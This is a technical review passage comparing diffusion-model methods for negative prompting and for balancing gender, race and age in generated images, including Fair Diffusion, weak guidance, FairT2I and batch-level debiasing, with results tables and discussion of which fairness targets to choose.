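Chen and colleagues explain that in a model with many steps, each subtraction changes the latent only a little, and the two estimates stay similar because both start from the same partly formed image. A few-step model jumps almost to the finished picture, so its estimates for two texts can show different scenes. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and one point is 0.8 in the first scene and 0.2 in the second. Guidance with w = 2.8 then gives 0.2 + 2.8 × 0.6 = 1.88, far outside the valid range, and few steps remain to correct it.

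Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, show the effect on SD3.5 Large Turbo with four steps. They asked for a Canadian winter landscape and used guidance at w = 2.8 to steer away from "lake". The lake stayed in the picture, and the trees became severely oversaturated.

Both groups therefore moved the subtraction inside the network. Chen and colleagues' normalized attention guidance (NAG) subtracts attention outputs, as the older method NASA does, but limits how far the result can move. VSF includes the unwanted text in the attention calculation with its sign reversed, so the text has the strongest effect where the image resembles the unwanted thing.

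Guo and Du compared these methods on 200 pairs of prompts that ask for something without an essential part, such as a bicycle without wheels. A model that can interpret images scored the results, shown here in percent:

| Method | Unwanted part absent | Prompt followed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-step model, no negative guidance | 19.5 | 99.0 | 96.8 |
| NAG, default settings | 22.0 | 99.3 | 96.8 |
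| NAG, strong settings | 32.0 | 97.5 | 90.1 |
| NASA | 38.0 | 97.0 | 86.7 |
| VSF, quality settings | 42.0 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| VSF, strong settings | 54.5 | 87.0 | 95.2 |
| Ordinary guidance, 28 steps | 30.0 | 100.0 | 95.6 |

The last row comes from a model with the usual number of steps, where subtracting noise estimates does work. It kept image quality high but left the unwanted part in 70% of the images, so removing something essential is hard even there. VSF removed more, but its strong settings followed the prompt less well. The scoring model also gave generous quality scores, and Guo and Du regard images that score below 90 as degraded.

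Neither group tested SEGA's thresholded edit, which might do less damage because it changes far fewer entries than ordinary guidance. But a four-step sampler would finish before a five-step warm-up did, so SEGA would have to start changing the image while its composition is still forming.

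## Balancing an attribute by choosing a direction at random for each image

Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich and colleagues built on SEGA in 2023, aims to balance a group's share across many images by steering each image separately. For each image, it picks a gender at random in the proportions the operator wants, then uses semantic guidance to steer the image toward that gender. It leaves the user's prompt unchanged. The journal version, *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2024), adds tests on age and on three other models.

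### The procedure for one image

The operator first writes a lookup table of terms that need balancing. The entry for "firefighter" might list the concepts "female person" and "male person" with a target of 50% each. For every image, the system then takes three steps:

1. It looks for a term from the table in the prompt. If there is none, it generates the image as usual.
2. It draws a value, such as "female", from the target distribution.
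3. At each denoising step, it adds the direction for the drawn value and subtracts the direction for its opposite, using SEGA's thresholded edit.

The system chooses the direction independently of what the image would have shown without guidance. If a seed would have produced a woman and the draw gives "male", the system steers the image toward a man. To aim for 70/30 instead of 50/50, the operator changes only the probability in the second step.

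Another advantage of subtracting the opposite concept is that it should change the effective guidance scale less than adding "female person" alone. Apart from the threshold, the edit is the edit scale times (female − male), as in FreeSliders, so much of what the two texts share, such as the presence of a person, cancels out.

The table is also a weakness. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* that the method does nothing for occupations missing from the table.

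### Why an even draw can give an uneven result

The draw gives the target share only if every push succeeds, meaning that the finished image shows the drawn value. Let d be the probability of drawing "female", F the success rate of pushes toward women and M the success rate of pushes toward men. Images of women come from successful pushes toward women and failed pushes toward men, so

share of women = dF + (1 − d)(1 − M).

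Suppose each direction is chosen half the time, and pushes toward men succeed 95% of the time but pushes toward women only 80%. The share of women is then 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5%. With an even draw, the share is 50% + (F − M)/2, where F and M are the success rates for pushes toward women and men, so it stays within 4 points of 50% only if the two rates differ by no more than 8 points. Equal failure rates cancel out only when the target is even. With a 70% target for women and an 80% success rate in both directions, the share is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 62%.

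Unequal success rates are likely when a model already favours one gender, because a push toward that gender usually has nothing to change. Suppose that pushes leave an image alone if it already shows the drawn gender, and otherwise convert it with probability c. If women made up a share p before the intervention, an even draw gives

share of women = p(1 − c) + c/2.

Because some pushes fail, the gap from 50% shrinks to 1 − c times its original size rather than closing completely. If 10% of firefighters are women before the pushes and c is 0.8, the share rises to 42%. Bringing it inside the 4-point band would require a c of at least 0.9. The further an occupation starts from 50%, the more reliable the pushes must be to bring it inside the band.

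An operator who knows the success rates can correct for them. In the first example, drawing "female" 60% of the time gives exactly 50% women. But the rates depend on the occupation, the wording and the model, so someone would have to measure them for each entry in the table.

Random draws can also leave a batch unbalanced, especially a small one. Even if every push succeeds, only about 25% of ten-image batches split five to five, and about 34% contain at least seven images of one gender. Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues (2025) criticise random draws for this reason in *FairGen* and keep a running tally instead. A fixed quota of five women and five men would also remove the variation from the draw, but not the variation from failed pushes.

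### The occupation experiment

Friedrich and colleagues tested Fair Diffusion on the occupation portraits described earlier, made with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They regenerated each portrait from the same seed, choosing the direction of guidance with a 50/50 draw. The original and regenerated sets each contained about 37,500 images, 250 per occupation.

The researchers divided the occupations into 64 with mostly women in the LAION training images and 86 others. Averaged over all occupations, ordinary Stable Diffusion came within 4 points of an even split because its surplus of women in some jobs offset its surplus of men in others. But the median for each group was well outside the band. With Fair Diffusion, both medians moved inside it, as did the shares for all six occupations that the researchers plotted individually, including firefighters and designers.

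A median can be close to the target even when individual shares are far above or below it, and Friedrich and colleagues found that the shares still varied for some occupations. They suggest this is because gender is not binary and outward appearance doesn't determine it. Simpler explanations are chance, which alone would put about one occupation in five outside the band, and guidance that failed to push images in the chosen direction.

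The method clearly failed for "dishwasher" because most of the generated images showed machines, as did most of the LAION images that matched the same phrase. Guidance toward "female person" can't correct gender in an image that contains no people. The word would still match an entry in the lookup table and trigger the edit, so a system in regular use would also need to check that the prompt refers to a person.

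The method also worked on an attribute with three values, apparent age. Most people in Stable Diffusion 1.5's images appeared to be 20 to 39, and few looked younger or older. For each image, Friedrich and colleagues picked one of three age groups with equal probability, added its concept and subtracted the other two. This brought each group's share within 4 percentage points of one third. The concept for ages 20 to 39 was "middle-aged person", which few people would use for a 25-year-old, so a concept can work even if its wording doesn't describe the group accurately.

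Fair Diffusion also reduced gender imbalance in Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFloyd IF, and Paella, which works on discrete image tokens instead of continuous numbers. None of these models uses the flow-based transformer design of SD3 and FLUX.

### Wording and non-binary instructions

The gender experiment's success depended on the exact edit texts. Friedrich and colleagues compared five versions. The table shows what each version added and subtracted when the draw gave "female", with the roles reversed for "male".

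| Added | Subtracted | Both medians within 4 points of 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| "female person" | "male person" | Yes |
| "female person" | Nothing | No |
| "female person" | "male person, female person" | No |
| "female gender" | "gender" | No |
| "female person" | "female person, male person, non-binary person" | No |

All five versions reduced the imbalance compared with ordinary Stable Diffusion. The third version shows how concepts can interfere with each other. If the direction for "male person, female person" were the average of the two separate directions, subtracting it from the direction for "female person" would leave only half of (female − male). A higher edit scale might make up for this, but Friedrich and colleagues kept the settings fairly low to limit other changes to the image.

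The fragile results for non-binary instructions come from the last version in the table. Adding "non-binary person" to the subtracted text seemed to have little influence, perhaps because Stable Diffusion barely recognises the term. The phrase appeared only among the concepts to avoid, so this did not test generating non-binary people. Such a test would also need more than FairFace's two gender labels.

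Balancing an attribute with a broad term can create a new imbalance within the group that the operator wanted to include, because the term can have a default of its own. For the prompt "a photo of a happy couple", adding "homosexual" and subtracting "heterosexual" often produced two men. Getting two women required the word "lesbian".

### What the experiment measured about quality

Friedrich and colleagues measured group shares but did not report FID, CLIP scores or human ratings of the images. Their evidence on fidelity is a set of example pairs in which the person's apparent gender changes while the pose, the background and the firefighter's helmet stay almost the same. These pairs show that a clean edit is possible, but not how often edits are clean among 37,500 images or whether the edited faces are as realistic as the originals.

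Kang and colleagues later found that balancing gender with Fair Diffusion lowered the CLIP score from 0.276 to 0.260 on Stable Diffusion 2 and from 0.296 to 0.286 on SDXL. Part of the drop could come from CLIP's own gender associations, and damaged faces barely affect a CLIP score, so it remains unclear how much balancing reduces realism.

### Writing the attribute into the prompt

A much simpler method makes the same random draw but writes the result into the prompt, turning "a firefighter" into "a female firefighter". It requires no extra noise estimates and works on models that users can access only through a text box.

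Friedrich and colleagues give two reasons for preferring guidance to rewriting the prompt. First, rewriting often changes the whole picture. In their examples, "female firefighter" altered helmets, clothes and backgrounds, and some images still did not clearly show a woman. Adding "if all individuals can be a firefighter irrespective of their gender" gave completely different pictures. Second, rewriting requires an understanding of language. A program has to find the right place for the new word, which is hard when the prompt only implies a person. Guidance uses the same separate instruction for every prompt.

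Both reasons are now somewhat weaker. Preserving the composition matters to a user editing an existing picture, but someone requesting a new image never sees the unedited version. Language models can now do the rewriting, which takes 300 to 500 milliseconds per new prompt in the system described in *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026).

Nizam and Davis's system sets a fixed quota for each group and writes a separate prompt for it, such as "a doctor with dark skin". They compared it with Fair Diffusion on 30 occupations, generating 50 images per occupation with each method. Both methods used Realistic Vision 5.1, a photorealistic variant of Stable Diffusion. The target was equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin tones. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the measured and target shares, so shares of 47%, 30% and 23% give an error of about 0.03.

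| Occupations | No intervention | Rewritten prompts with quotas | Fair Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| High status, such as judge | 0.179 | 0.023 | 0.077 |
| Moderate status, such as nurse | 0.122 | 0.027 | 0.009 |
| Low status, such as janitor | 0.087 | 0.039 | 0.170 |
| Average | 0.129 | 0.030 | 0.086 |

Fair Diffusion worked best for moderate-status occupations but made images of low-status ones less balanced. Nizam and Davis attribute this to an edit that reinforced the model's tendency toward darker skin in those jobs. More generally, they argue that captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, so a model responds strongly to "dark skin" and hardly at all to "light skin".

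Such one-sided responses could account for the result. Without intervention, 48% of the people in low-status jobs had dark skin and 24% had light skin. If the system drew each tone a third of the time, pushes toward dark skin always succeeded, and the other pushes changed nothing, the dark share would rise to 1/3 + 2/3 × 48% = 65%. The error would then be about 0.15, close to the measured 0.170. An even draw can therefore increase an imbalance if the model responds to only one of the values.

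Rewriting prompts has the same weakness. EntiGen, an earlier method that adds fixed phrases to the prompt, had an average error of 0.378, nearly three times the error with no intervention. Of its images of people in low-status jobs, 93% showed dark skin. A quota sets how many images use each prompt but can't ensure that the model follows it, so the better results of Nizam and Davis must depend partly on their wording.

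Their table also calls for some caution, because it lists an error of 0.179 without intervention, while they report that at least 69% of people in high-status jobs had light skin and under 2% had dark skin, which implies an error above 0.22. They also did not test whether the added words changed other features, such as clothing or setting. However, their quotas reduced the error on all three other models they tested, including DALL-E 2, a closed model on which outside users cannot run Fair Diffusion.

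Kang and colleagues ranked the methods differently after testing them on harder prompts. Their benchmark has 2,000 prompts from ten areas, including healthcare, finance and criminal justice, and many describe a whole scene. The prompt-rewriting method they tested named the randomly chosen attribute in the prompt.

| Model and attribute | Bias score: ordinary / rewritten / Fair Diffusion | CLIP score: ordinary / rewritten / Fair Diffusion |
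|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2, gender | 0.734 / 0.508 / 0.714 | 0.276 / 0.247 / 0.260 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, race | 0.500 / 0.379 / 0.364 | 0.276 / 0.240 / 0.258 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, age | 0.894 / 0.749 / 0.729 | 0.276 / 0.243 / 0.257 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, all three | 0.709 / 0.792 / 0.682 | 0.276 / 0.256 / 0.248 |
| SDXL, gender | 0.730 / 0.483 / 0.452 | 0.296 / 0.279 / 0.286 |
| SDXL, race | 0.718 / 0.364 / 0.334 | 0.296 / 0.284 / 0.288 |
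| SDXL, age | 0.829 / 0.784 / 0.675 | 0.296 / 0.285 / 0.277 |
| SDXL, all three | 0.759 / 0.746 / 0.723 | 0.296 / 0.289 / 0.250 |

Fair Diffusion had a lower bias score than rewriting in seven of the eight comparisons, often by a small margin, and a higher CLIP score in five. The bias scores can only be used for ranking, because most of them exceed 0.5. Kang and colleagues define the score as the distance between a group's share and its target, which can't be more than 0.5 when the target is 50%.

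Fair Diffusion lost only one comparison, gender on Stable Diffusion 2, and its performance there depended heavily on the prompts. It reduced gender bias by 34.5% on a benchmark of short occupation prompts but by only 2.7% on these more complex ones. Kang and colleagues blame its "static" direction, although SEGA recalculates the direction at every step and only the edit text stays the same. A generic text such as "female person" may still be a poor guide when the person is a small part of the picture.

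Asking for fairness in general terms works less well than naming a group. Shen and colleagues added a sentence with wording such as "irrespective of their gender" to Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompts for 50 occupations. The average gap between the shares of men and women fell only from 67 to 56 percentage points, still equivalent to a 78 to 22 split.

There is little evidence for newer models. In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied Fair Diffusion to FLUX.1-dev and found that their own method, which edits the network's internal features, produced a more diverse set of people than Fair Diffusion did. They argue that text-based interventions can miss bias that forms inside the image network.

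For new images of simple subjects, rewriting the prompt with a fixed quota is therefore sensible to try first, provided someone checks how the model responds to each descriptor. Guidance is more useful when the composition has to stay the same or when the operator wants to adjust the strength of the change.

### Which target is fair?

Fair Diffusion accepts any target, so someone has to make a partly political choice that better engineering can't settle. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, finds that some studies define fairness as equal shares and others as real-world proportions. It also notes that most studies aim for a gap of zero without a tolerance band, which makes it hard to distinguish chance variation from systematic unfairness. Friedrich and colleagues, who use a 4-point band, are an exception.

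The best argument for an equal split is that pictures influence who people think belongs in a job. An equal split doesn't reproduce past discrimination in new images, and anyone can check it without employment data. Friedrich and colleagues add that seeing their own gender in an unexpected occupation may encourage young people to pursue it.

What counts as an equal share depends on how the groups are defined. Shen and colleagues merged FairFace's seven racial categories into four because their classifiers could not separate some of them reliably. One group combined White, Middle Eastern and Latino people, another contained only Indian people, and each had a target of 25%. If all seven categories had equal shares, the first group would make up 43% and Indian people 14%. Equal shares can also be plainly wrong for a historical scene. Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating people after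 a backlash over historically inaccurate images, an episode that Chen and colleagues cite in their FairFlow paper as evidence of public concern.

An illustration for an article about today's nurses arguably should resemble today's nurses, which favours using **workforce statistics** as the target, and an outside source can confirm the figures. But the operator must choose a country and a year, and the figures may reflect barriers that kept some people out of the job. Many prompts also have no suitable statistic. Nizam and Davis found none for "a smiling person", and they reject arrest records for "a person suspected of a crime" because these partly reflect how the police operate. For such prompts, they use equal shares of skin tones.

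Matching the **training data** would avoid imposing the developer's view of society, and amplification would still count as an error. But those proportions were not designed to be fair. Friedrich and colleagues observe that LAION contains many stock photos and represents neither reality nor the whole internet. The target would also depend on which captions count as a match for the prompt, a choice that accounted for about two thirds of the apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion.

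Letting the user set the target allows for different purposes. Shen and colleagues chose 75% young and 25% old people, while Kang and colleagues treat the definition of a fair distribution as outside the scope of their research. *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) organises its audit of gender bias by the risk of each use. Friedrich and colleagues describe advertisements that temporarily over-represent a group to draw attention to discrimination. Nizam and Davis want each system to record its chosen target and sources, so that others can compare the target with the results and object to it.

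But most users will probably never set a target, and someone who generates a single image can't control a proportion at all. Whoever writes the lookup table would then set the default proportions that the public sees. In an online service, that is usually the company that runs it. The default therefore still needs to be justified, even if users can change it.

The same control can also create imbalance. An operator who sets the probability of drawing "female" to zero, with a 95% success rate for pushes toward men, would get 5% women. As a stress test, Nizam and Davis set a target of 80% Black people for high-status occupations, and 43 of the 50 images fell into the darkest of six skin-tone categories. A target that excludes Black people would work just as well if the model responded equally well to it. Both groups acknowledge the risk, and Friedrich and colleagues call for ways to detect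 malicious use.

A user can already type "a male doctor", so the tool gives individuals little new power to exclude anyone. An operator gains much more, because a hidden table can change the images of everyone who types "a doctor" without leaving any trace in their prompts. A public record of the target would make such a change visible, provided outsiders could also generate enough images to check the record.

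## Steering through text embeddings, internal features and whole batches

Semantic guidance edits the noise estimate after the network has produced it. Other methods intervene earlier, by changing the prompt's embedding or the network's internal activations. This usually avoids the extra network evaluation that SEGA needs for each concept. Some methods also steer a whole batch of images together, so that only some of the people in them have to change.

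### Weak guidance and the starting noise

When Kim and colleagues (2024) generated 1,000 images of CEOs with Stable Diffusion 1.5, only 30 showed women. They wanted to know whether the starting noise that leads to these rare images is scattered at random or clustered in regions that a small push could reach. Their *mode test* has three steps:

1. Generate images with a prompt that names the rarer group, such as "a photo of a female CEO".
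2. Add random noise to these images until they resemble ordinary starting noise.
3. Denoise the result with the neutral prompt "a photo of a CEO".

For doctors, CEOs, nurses and teachers, the rarer gender appeared more often when generation started from a noised image of that gender than when it started from ordinary noise. Kim and colleagues conclude that such starting points form "minority regions". The test supports this only partly, because a noised latent still contains the original picture, scaled by √ᾱₜ, and this faint trace may be what makes the rarer gender reappear. Even so, the result would show that a weak signal at the start can decide the gender.

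In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues began denoising with the prompt that names the rarer group, then switched to the neutral one. The later they switched, the larger the group's share became.

Their method, *weak guidance*, applies a similar early push through the text embedding. It calculates

direction = E(attribute) − E(empty text),

where E is the text embedding, as in StayFair. The text encoder always returns the same number of vectors. A special end token marks where the prompt stops, and padding fills the remaining positions. Weak guidance adds the direction only from the end token onward and then rescales each changed vector to its original length. The vectors for the prompt's own words stay the same. As in Fair Diffusion, the system draws the attribute value at random for each image. The sampler first uses only the changed embedding, then alternates between it and the original.

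Adding the direction only from the end token onward leaves the word vectors unchanged, which preserves what the user explicitly asked for. When a prompt specified a man and the added direction was "female", this method gave mostly men, while adding the direction at every position gave mostly women.

### How well weak guidance balances and preserves images

The table gives the share of the rarer gender in 1,000 Stable Diffusion 1.5 images per occupation, for the prompt "A photo of a/an {occupation}".

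| Occupation and rarer gender | No intervention | Fair Diffusion | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO, women | 3.0% | 45.2% | 38.9% |
| Doctor, women | 8.1% | 50.2% | 33.4% |
| Pilot, women | 15.0% | 73.9% | 40.8% |
| Technician, women | 0.7% | 55.3% | 16.4% |
| Fashion designer, men | 7.8% | 33.3% | 45.1% |
| Librarian, men | 19.4% | 30.0% | 42.1% |
| Teacher, men | 22.2% | 20.5% | 49.2% |
| Nurse, men | 0.7% | 16.2% | 3.9% |

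The average gap from an even gender split was 40 points, and both methods reduced it to about 17. Fair Diffusion pushed more strongly toward women than toward men, so it overshot for pilots and had no effect for teachers. Weak guidance raised the share of women among technicians only to 16.4% and hardly changed the images of nurses.

The effect of weak guidance almost disappeared with other wordings. Kim and colleagues (2024) also tested 35 occupations with five less standard prompts, such as "a painting of a CEO" and "a CEO laughing". Averaging the gaps in their results gives 32 points with no intervention, 32 with weak guidance and 13 with Fair Diffusion. Under weak guidance, women made up 6% of the CEOs with these prompts, compared with 38.9% with the standard prompt. Guidance weak enough to preserve an explicit "male" may be too weak for many neutral prompts.

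On newer models, again with the standard wording, weak guidance reduced the average gap from 36 to 24 points for SDXL and from 48 to 35 for SD3, though the nurses SD3 generated were still almost all female.

Weak guidance was much better than Fair Diffusion at preserving a gender specified in the prompt. For "a photo of a male pilot" on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 91% of the images showed men with weak guidance, compared with 29% with Fair Diffusion, which sometimes randomly selected "female" and overrode the prompt. A rule that turns Fair Diffusion off for such prompts would avoid this problem.

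Kim and colleagues measured quality by generating images for 30,000 COCO captions and computing CLIP score and CMMD. CMMD compares sets of images as FID does, but uses CLIP features, and lower values are better.

| Model | No intervention: CLIP score / CMMD | Fair Diffusion | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 26.42 / 0.532 | 26.03 / 0.586 | 26.56 / 0.509 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 26.55 / 0.524 | 25.91 / 0.602 | 26.29 / 0.549 |
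| SDXL | 26.51 / 0.794 | – | 26.58 / 0.757 |
| SD3 | 26.54 / 0.646 | – | 26.48 / 0.664 |

Weak guidance left these scores nearly unchanged. When 40 people were surveyed about image quality, 25% of their answers favored its images, 30% favored the ordinary ones and 45% were ties. Fair Diffusion lowered the scores and sometimes produced a cat or a giraffe with human features. But its lookup table would normally leave captions about animals alone, so the comparison probably exaggerates its harm in normal use. COCO captions are also a poor test of quality in the balanced occupation portraits, where Kim and colleagues noticed that Fair Diffusion could mix male and female features in one person.

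### Opposite reactions to the guidance scale

The two methods respond differently when a user changes the guidance scale, because they add the attribute in different places. Leaving out the threshold and the alternation between embeddings, they use

Fair Diffusion: null + w × (prompt − null) + edit

Weak guidance: null + w × (prompt with attribute − null).

In Fair Diffusion, raising the guidance scale w strengthens the prompt but not the edit, so the prompt's own associations increasingly dominate. In weak guidance, w also multiplies the attribute, so the attribute is weak when w is low. Kim and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at five guidance scales and confirmed that images remained unbalanced with Fair Diffusion at high scales and with weak guidance at low ones.

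They then combined each method with StayFair's shifted null prompt, moving the null prompt away from the gender drawn for each image. The gaps and ranges below are in percentage points.

| Method | Average gap | Worst gap | Range across scales | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Diffusion | 5.4 | 10.8 | 10.2 | 27.33 |
| Fair Diffusion + StayFair | 3.8 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 27.20 |
| Weak guidance | 6.6 | 12.0 | 8.6 | 27.38 |
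| Weak guidance + StayFair | 2.9 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 27.20 |

The small drop in CLIP score came with slightly higher aesthetic scores and slightly lower PickScores. The shifted null prompt also pushes images toward the drawn gender at every guidance scale above 1, so some of the improvement may come from stronger steering.

### FairT2I and the weighted sum of scores

Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, start from a formula that shows what balancing requires. The density of "doctor" images is a weighted sum of the densities of female and male doctors. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient gives

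score(prompt) = Σ P(z | noisy image, prompt) × score(prompt, z),

where the sum runs over the attribute values z. The weights depend on the current image. In pure noise they equal the model's usual shares, and once a woman has taken shape, the weight for "female" is close to 1. To get different shares, a sampler would start from the target shares and let the weights adapt as each picture forms.

Those changing weights are hard to compute, so Sakurai and Sato assume that they depend only on the prompt. Taken literally, this assumption would not produce a balanced set, because with two fixed weights of one half, the sampler targets the geometric mean of the two densities instead of their average. For example, if images of women are normally distributed around +2 on some scale and images of men around −2, both with variance 1, the geometric mean is a single normal curve around 0, so most images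 would fall between the groups.

FairT2I avoids this in practice by drawing one value for each image and adding it to the prompt, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary". Choosing a group and then sampling within it gives the right mixture, provided the model follows the text. The method is therefore a form of prompt rewriting. It adds a language model that lists the attributes that may need balancing for each prompt, such as age, race or time of day, and this step is new.

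A temperature T sets the target between real-world figures and an even split:

P(z) ∝ exp(log(real-world share of z)/T) = (real-world share of z)^(1/T).

If 30% of the people in an occupation are women, the target for women is 30% at T = 1 and 40% at T = 2, and it approaches 50% as T grows. The experiments used equal shares.

Sakurai and Sato tested the method on SD3.5 Large, which drew nine white men for "A portrait photo of a firefighter". Twenty people rated grids of nine images on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the results for occupation prompts:

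| Method | Quality | Prompt adherence | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.97 | 4.08 | 2.79 |
| FairT2I with GPT-4o | 3.96 | 3.79 | 3.92 |
| FairT2I with DeepSeek-V3 | 4.04 | 3.93 | 3.75 |

Diversity increased by about one point, quality stayed the same and prompt adherence fell slightly. For general prompts not about occupations, diversity rose from 2.76 to 3.44 with GPT-4o and 3.34 with DeepSeek-V3, while adherence fell from 4.16 to 4.02 with both models. Added details may make the image model follow the rest of the prompt less closely, though Sakurai and Sato did not isolate the cause.

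The language model's list can also introduce its own bias. DeepSeek-V3 listed only one gender for 35 of 131 occupations. When it supplied the attributes for nurses, 49% of the images most resembled multiracial women and very few resembled men.

### Why a batch can leave most people unchanged

Choosing each image's target attribute at random requires more changes than balancing does. Suppose a model would produce 30 women and 70 men, and the target is an even split. On average, the random draws would change 35 of the men to women and 15 of the women to men, for a total of 50 changes, when changing 20 men to women would be enough. With an even draw, half the images have to change on average, whatever the original shares are. A method that balances the whole batch together needs to change only enough images to reach the target.

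Guidance applied to a whole batch can also choose the images that are easiest to change. In *Balancing Act*, Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024) pushed generated female faces toward "male" and sorted them into four groups by how confidently a classifier recognised them as female. The two least certain groups changed easily and gave good images, but the two most certain groups became distorted. By the time the attribute is clear enough to detect, many facial features have already formed, so reversing it damages the image.

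Balancing Act reads the attribute from *bottleneck features*, the signals in the middle of the denoising network used by Stable Diffusion 1.5, where its layers are narrowest. At each step, the method:

1. passes every image's bottleneck features to a small linear predictor, which returns the probability of each attribute value;
2. averages these probabilities over the batch;
3. measures the distance between the average and the target shares;
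4. adjusts the features to reduce that distance, then lets the rest of the network calculate the noise estimates.

The adjustment is

new features = features − γ × gradient of the distance,

where γ sets the strength. The gradient is largest for uncertain images. If the predictor gives a probability p for "female", a small change in its underlying score changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a clearly recognisable person receives about 25 times less push than an ambiguous one.

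The averaging cannot distinguish fifty clearly female and fifty clearly male faces from a hundred androgynous faces with p = 0.5, because both batches average 50%. The fairness measure in this experiment, *fairness discrepancy*, has the same problem, since it is the Euclidean distance between a classifier's average probabilities and equal shares. For two groups, this distance is √2 times the gap from 50%, so 0.049 corresponds to a gap of about 3.5 percentage points.

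Parihar and colleagues compared their method to one that guides each image toward a preset value. They used P2, a diffusion model that generates celebrity faces without a prompt, and made 10,000 images per attribute. Each cell gives the discrepancy and the FID against a balanced set of photographs.

| Attribute | No intervention | Preset value per image | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.178 / 54.59 | 0.113 / 51.46 | 0.049 / 50.27 |
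| Race | 0.334 / 60.01 | 0.184 / 56.53 | 0.113 / 52.38 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.251 / 75.21 | 0.118 / 57.63 | 0.014 / 51.78 |

Batch guidance had the best results in all three rows, although part of the FID improvement comes from matching the reference set's proportions. A low FID also doesn't guarantee good images. In the same experiment, an older method that edits the bottleneck features directly had the lowest discrepancy (0.001) and FID (37.40) for gender, but its images contained visible artifacts and looked alike.

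Batch guidance had only a small advantage on Stable Diffusion 1.5. For doctors, it reached a discrepancy of 0.015 and an FID of 67.36, compared with 0.021 and 68.43 for preset values and 0.035 and 74.37 for Fair Diffusion. For firefighters, however, Fair Diffusion was better than batch guidance on both measures, with a discrepancy of 0.036 and an FID of 68.33, compared with 0.093 and 69.41.

A batch method needs several images of the same kind. In the face tests, batches of two gave a discrepancy of 0.108 and an FID of 60.12, while batches of 100 gave 0.046 and 51.64. Increasing the batch size to eight gave most of the FID improvement. With one image, the average is that image's probability, so a 50% target would push the sampler toward an ambiguous person. A service that generates images one at a time would therefore need another method, such as drawing a value for each image or keeping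 a running tally.

### Batch methods without labels

Balancing Act needs labelled examples to train its predictor. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Parihar and colleagues had to generate 10,000 images of men and women, because a predictor trained on celebrity photographs didn't work with that model.

*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas, WACV 2026) presents SelfDebias, a method that needs neither labels nor a named attribute. It generates 2,000 images for a prompt and trains a small network to predict each image's CLIP vector from its bottleneck features. It then groups similar predictions into clusters and, during sampling, pushes the batch toward equal use of them. If it splits the clusters further, the smaller ones get less weight.

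For faces from Stable Diffusion 1.5, two clusters happened to correspond to gender. SelfDebias reduced the gender discrepancy from 0.317 to 0.009, while FID fell from 72.37 to 70.52. Vardhana and colleagues also reused the clusters from "a photo of a person" for occupations. Gender imbalance, where 0 is an even split, fell from 0.78 to 0.18 for doctors and from 0.86 to 0.06 for librarians.

Balancing more features at once damaged the images. With many smaller clusters, the race discrepancy fell from 0.387 to 0.237 and the age discrepancy from 0.488 to 0.272, but FID rose to 87.08. Because the clusters need not match groups that people care about, SelfDebias could make "a fantasy creature" more varied, raising humanoid creatures from 30% to 40% of the images, but an operator has no direct way to request a given share of older women.

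d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, restore that control by describing the attribute in sentences, such as "a person with eyeglasses" and "a person without eyeglasses". SigLIP 2, a model that matches images with text as CLIP does, turns each sentence into a vector. The differences between these vectors define the directions of the attribute.

SigLIP 2 is unreliable on half-noisy images, so Debias Anything trains an adapter, a small network that predicts the finished image's SigLIP 2 vector from the generator's internal features. A common alternative is to denoise the image in a single step and analyse the result, but early in sampling that result is only a blur. The adapter is trained without attribute labels, and one adapter per generator works for every attribute.

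At each step, the method assigns every image in the batch an attribute value, matching the target shares while maximizing the total similarity between images and their assigned values. With two values, this amounts to ranking the images by the difference between their two similarity scores. Suppose the "female" score minus the "male" score is 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and −0.20 for four images, and the target is two women and two men. The first two images get "female" and the last two get "male", so only the third has to change. Guidance then pushes each image toward its assigned value, which avoids balancing the batch by making everyone ambiguous.

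Fairness guidance also changes images that already match their assigned attribute. An image of a woman assigned "female" is still pushed toward a more typical female face. In examples from d'Audiffret and colleagues, fairness guidance alone made every face frontal and centred, so they added a diversity term. This term adds noise to the predicted final image, denoises it again and compares the SigLIP 2 predictions for the two versions. Typical images barely change in this process, while unusual ones become more typical, so guidance toward a larger difference favours unusual images.

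d'Audiffret and colleagues repeated the celebrity-face test with their own runs of both methods. Their discrepancies are not comparable with those in the earlier table, partly because they applied the CLEAM correction for classifier errors to gender and eyeglasses. The two settings of Debias Anything below, both with the diversity term, favour quality or fairness.

| Discrepancy / FID | No intervention | Balancing Act | Debias Anything, quality | Debias Anything, fairness |
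|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.257 / 54.9 | 0.043 / 50.1 | 0.050 / 48.7 | 0.008 / 50.0 |
| Race | 0.606 / 62.8 | 0.182 / 52.0 | 0.147 / 52.7 | 0.008 / 58.0 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.666 / 73.9 | 0.187 / 50.5 | 0.184 / 45.2 | 0.065 / 59.8 |

At similar fairness, the version without labels matched or improved on Balancing Act's FID, except on race, where it was slightly worse. Moving closer to the target worsened FID by about 5 points for race and 15 for eyeglasses. Gender needed less correction, and its FID worsened only slightly.

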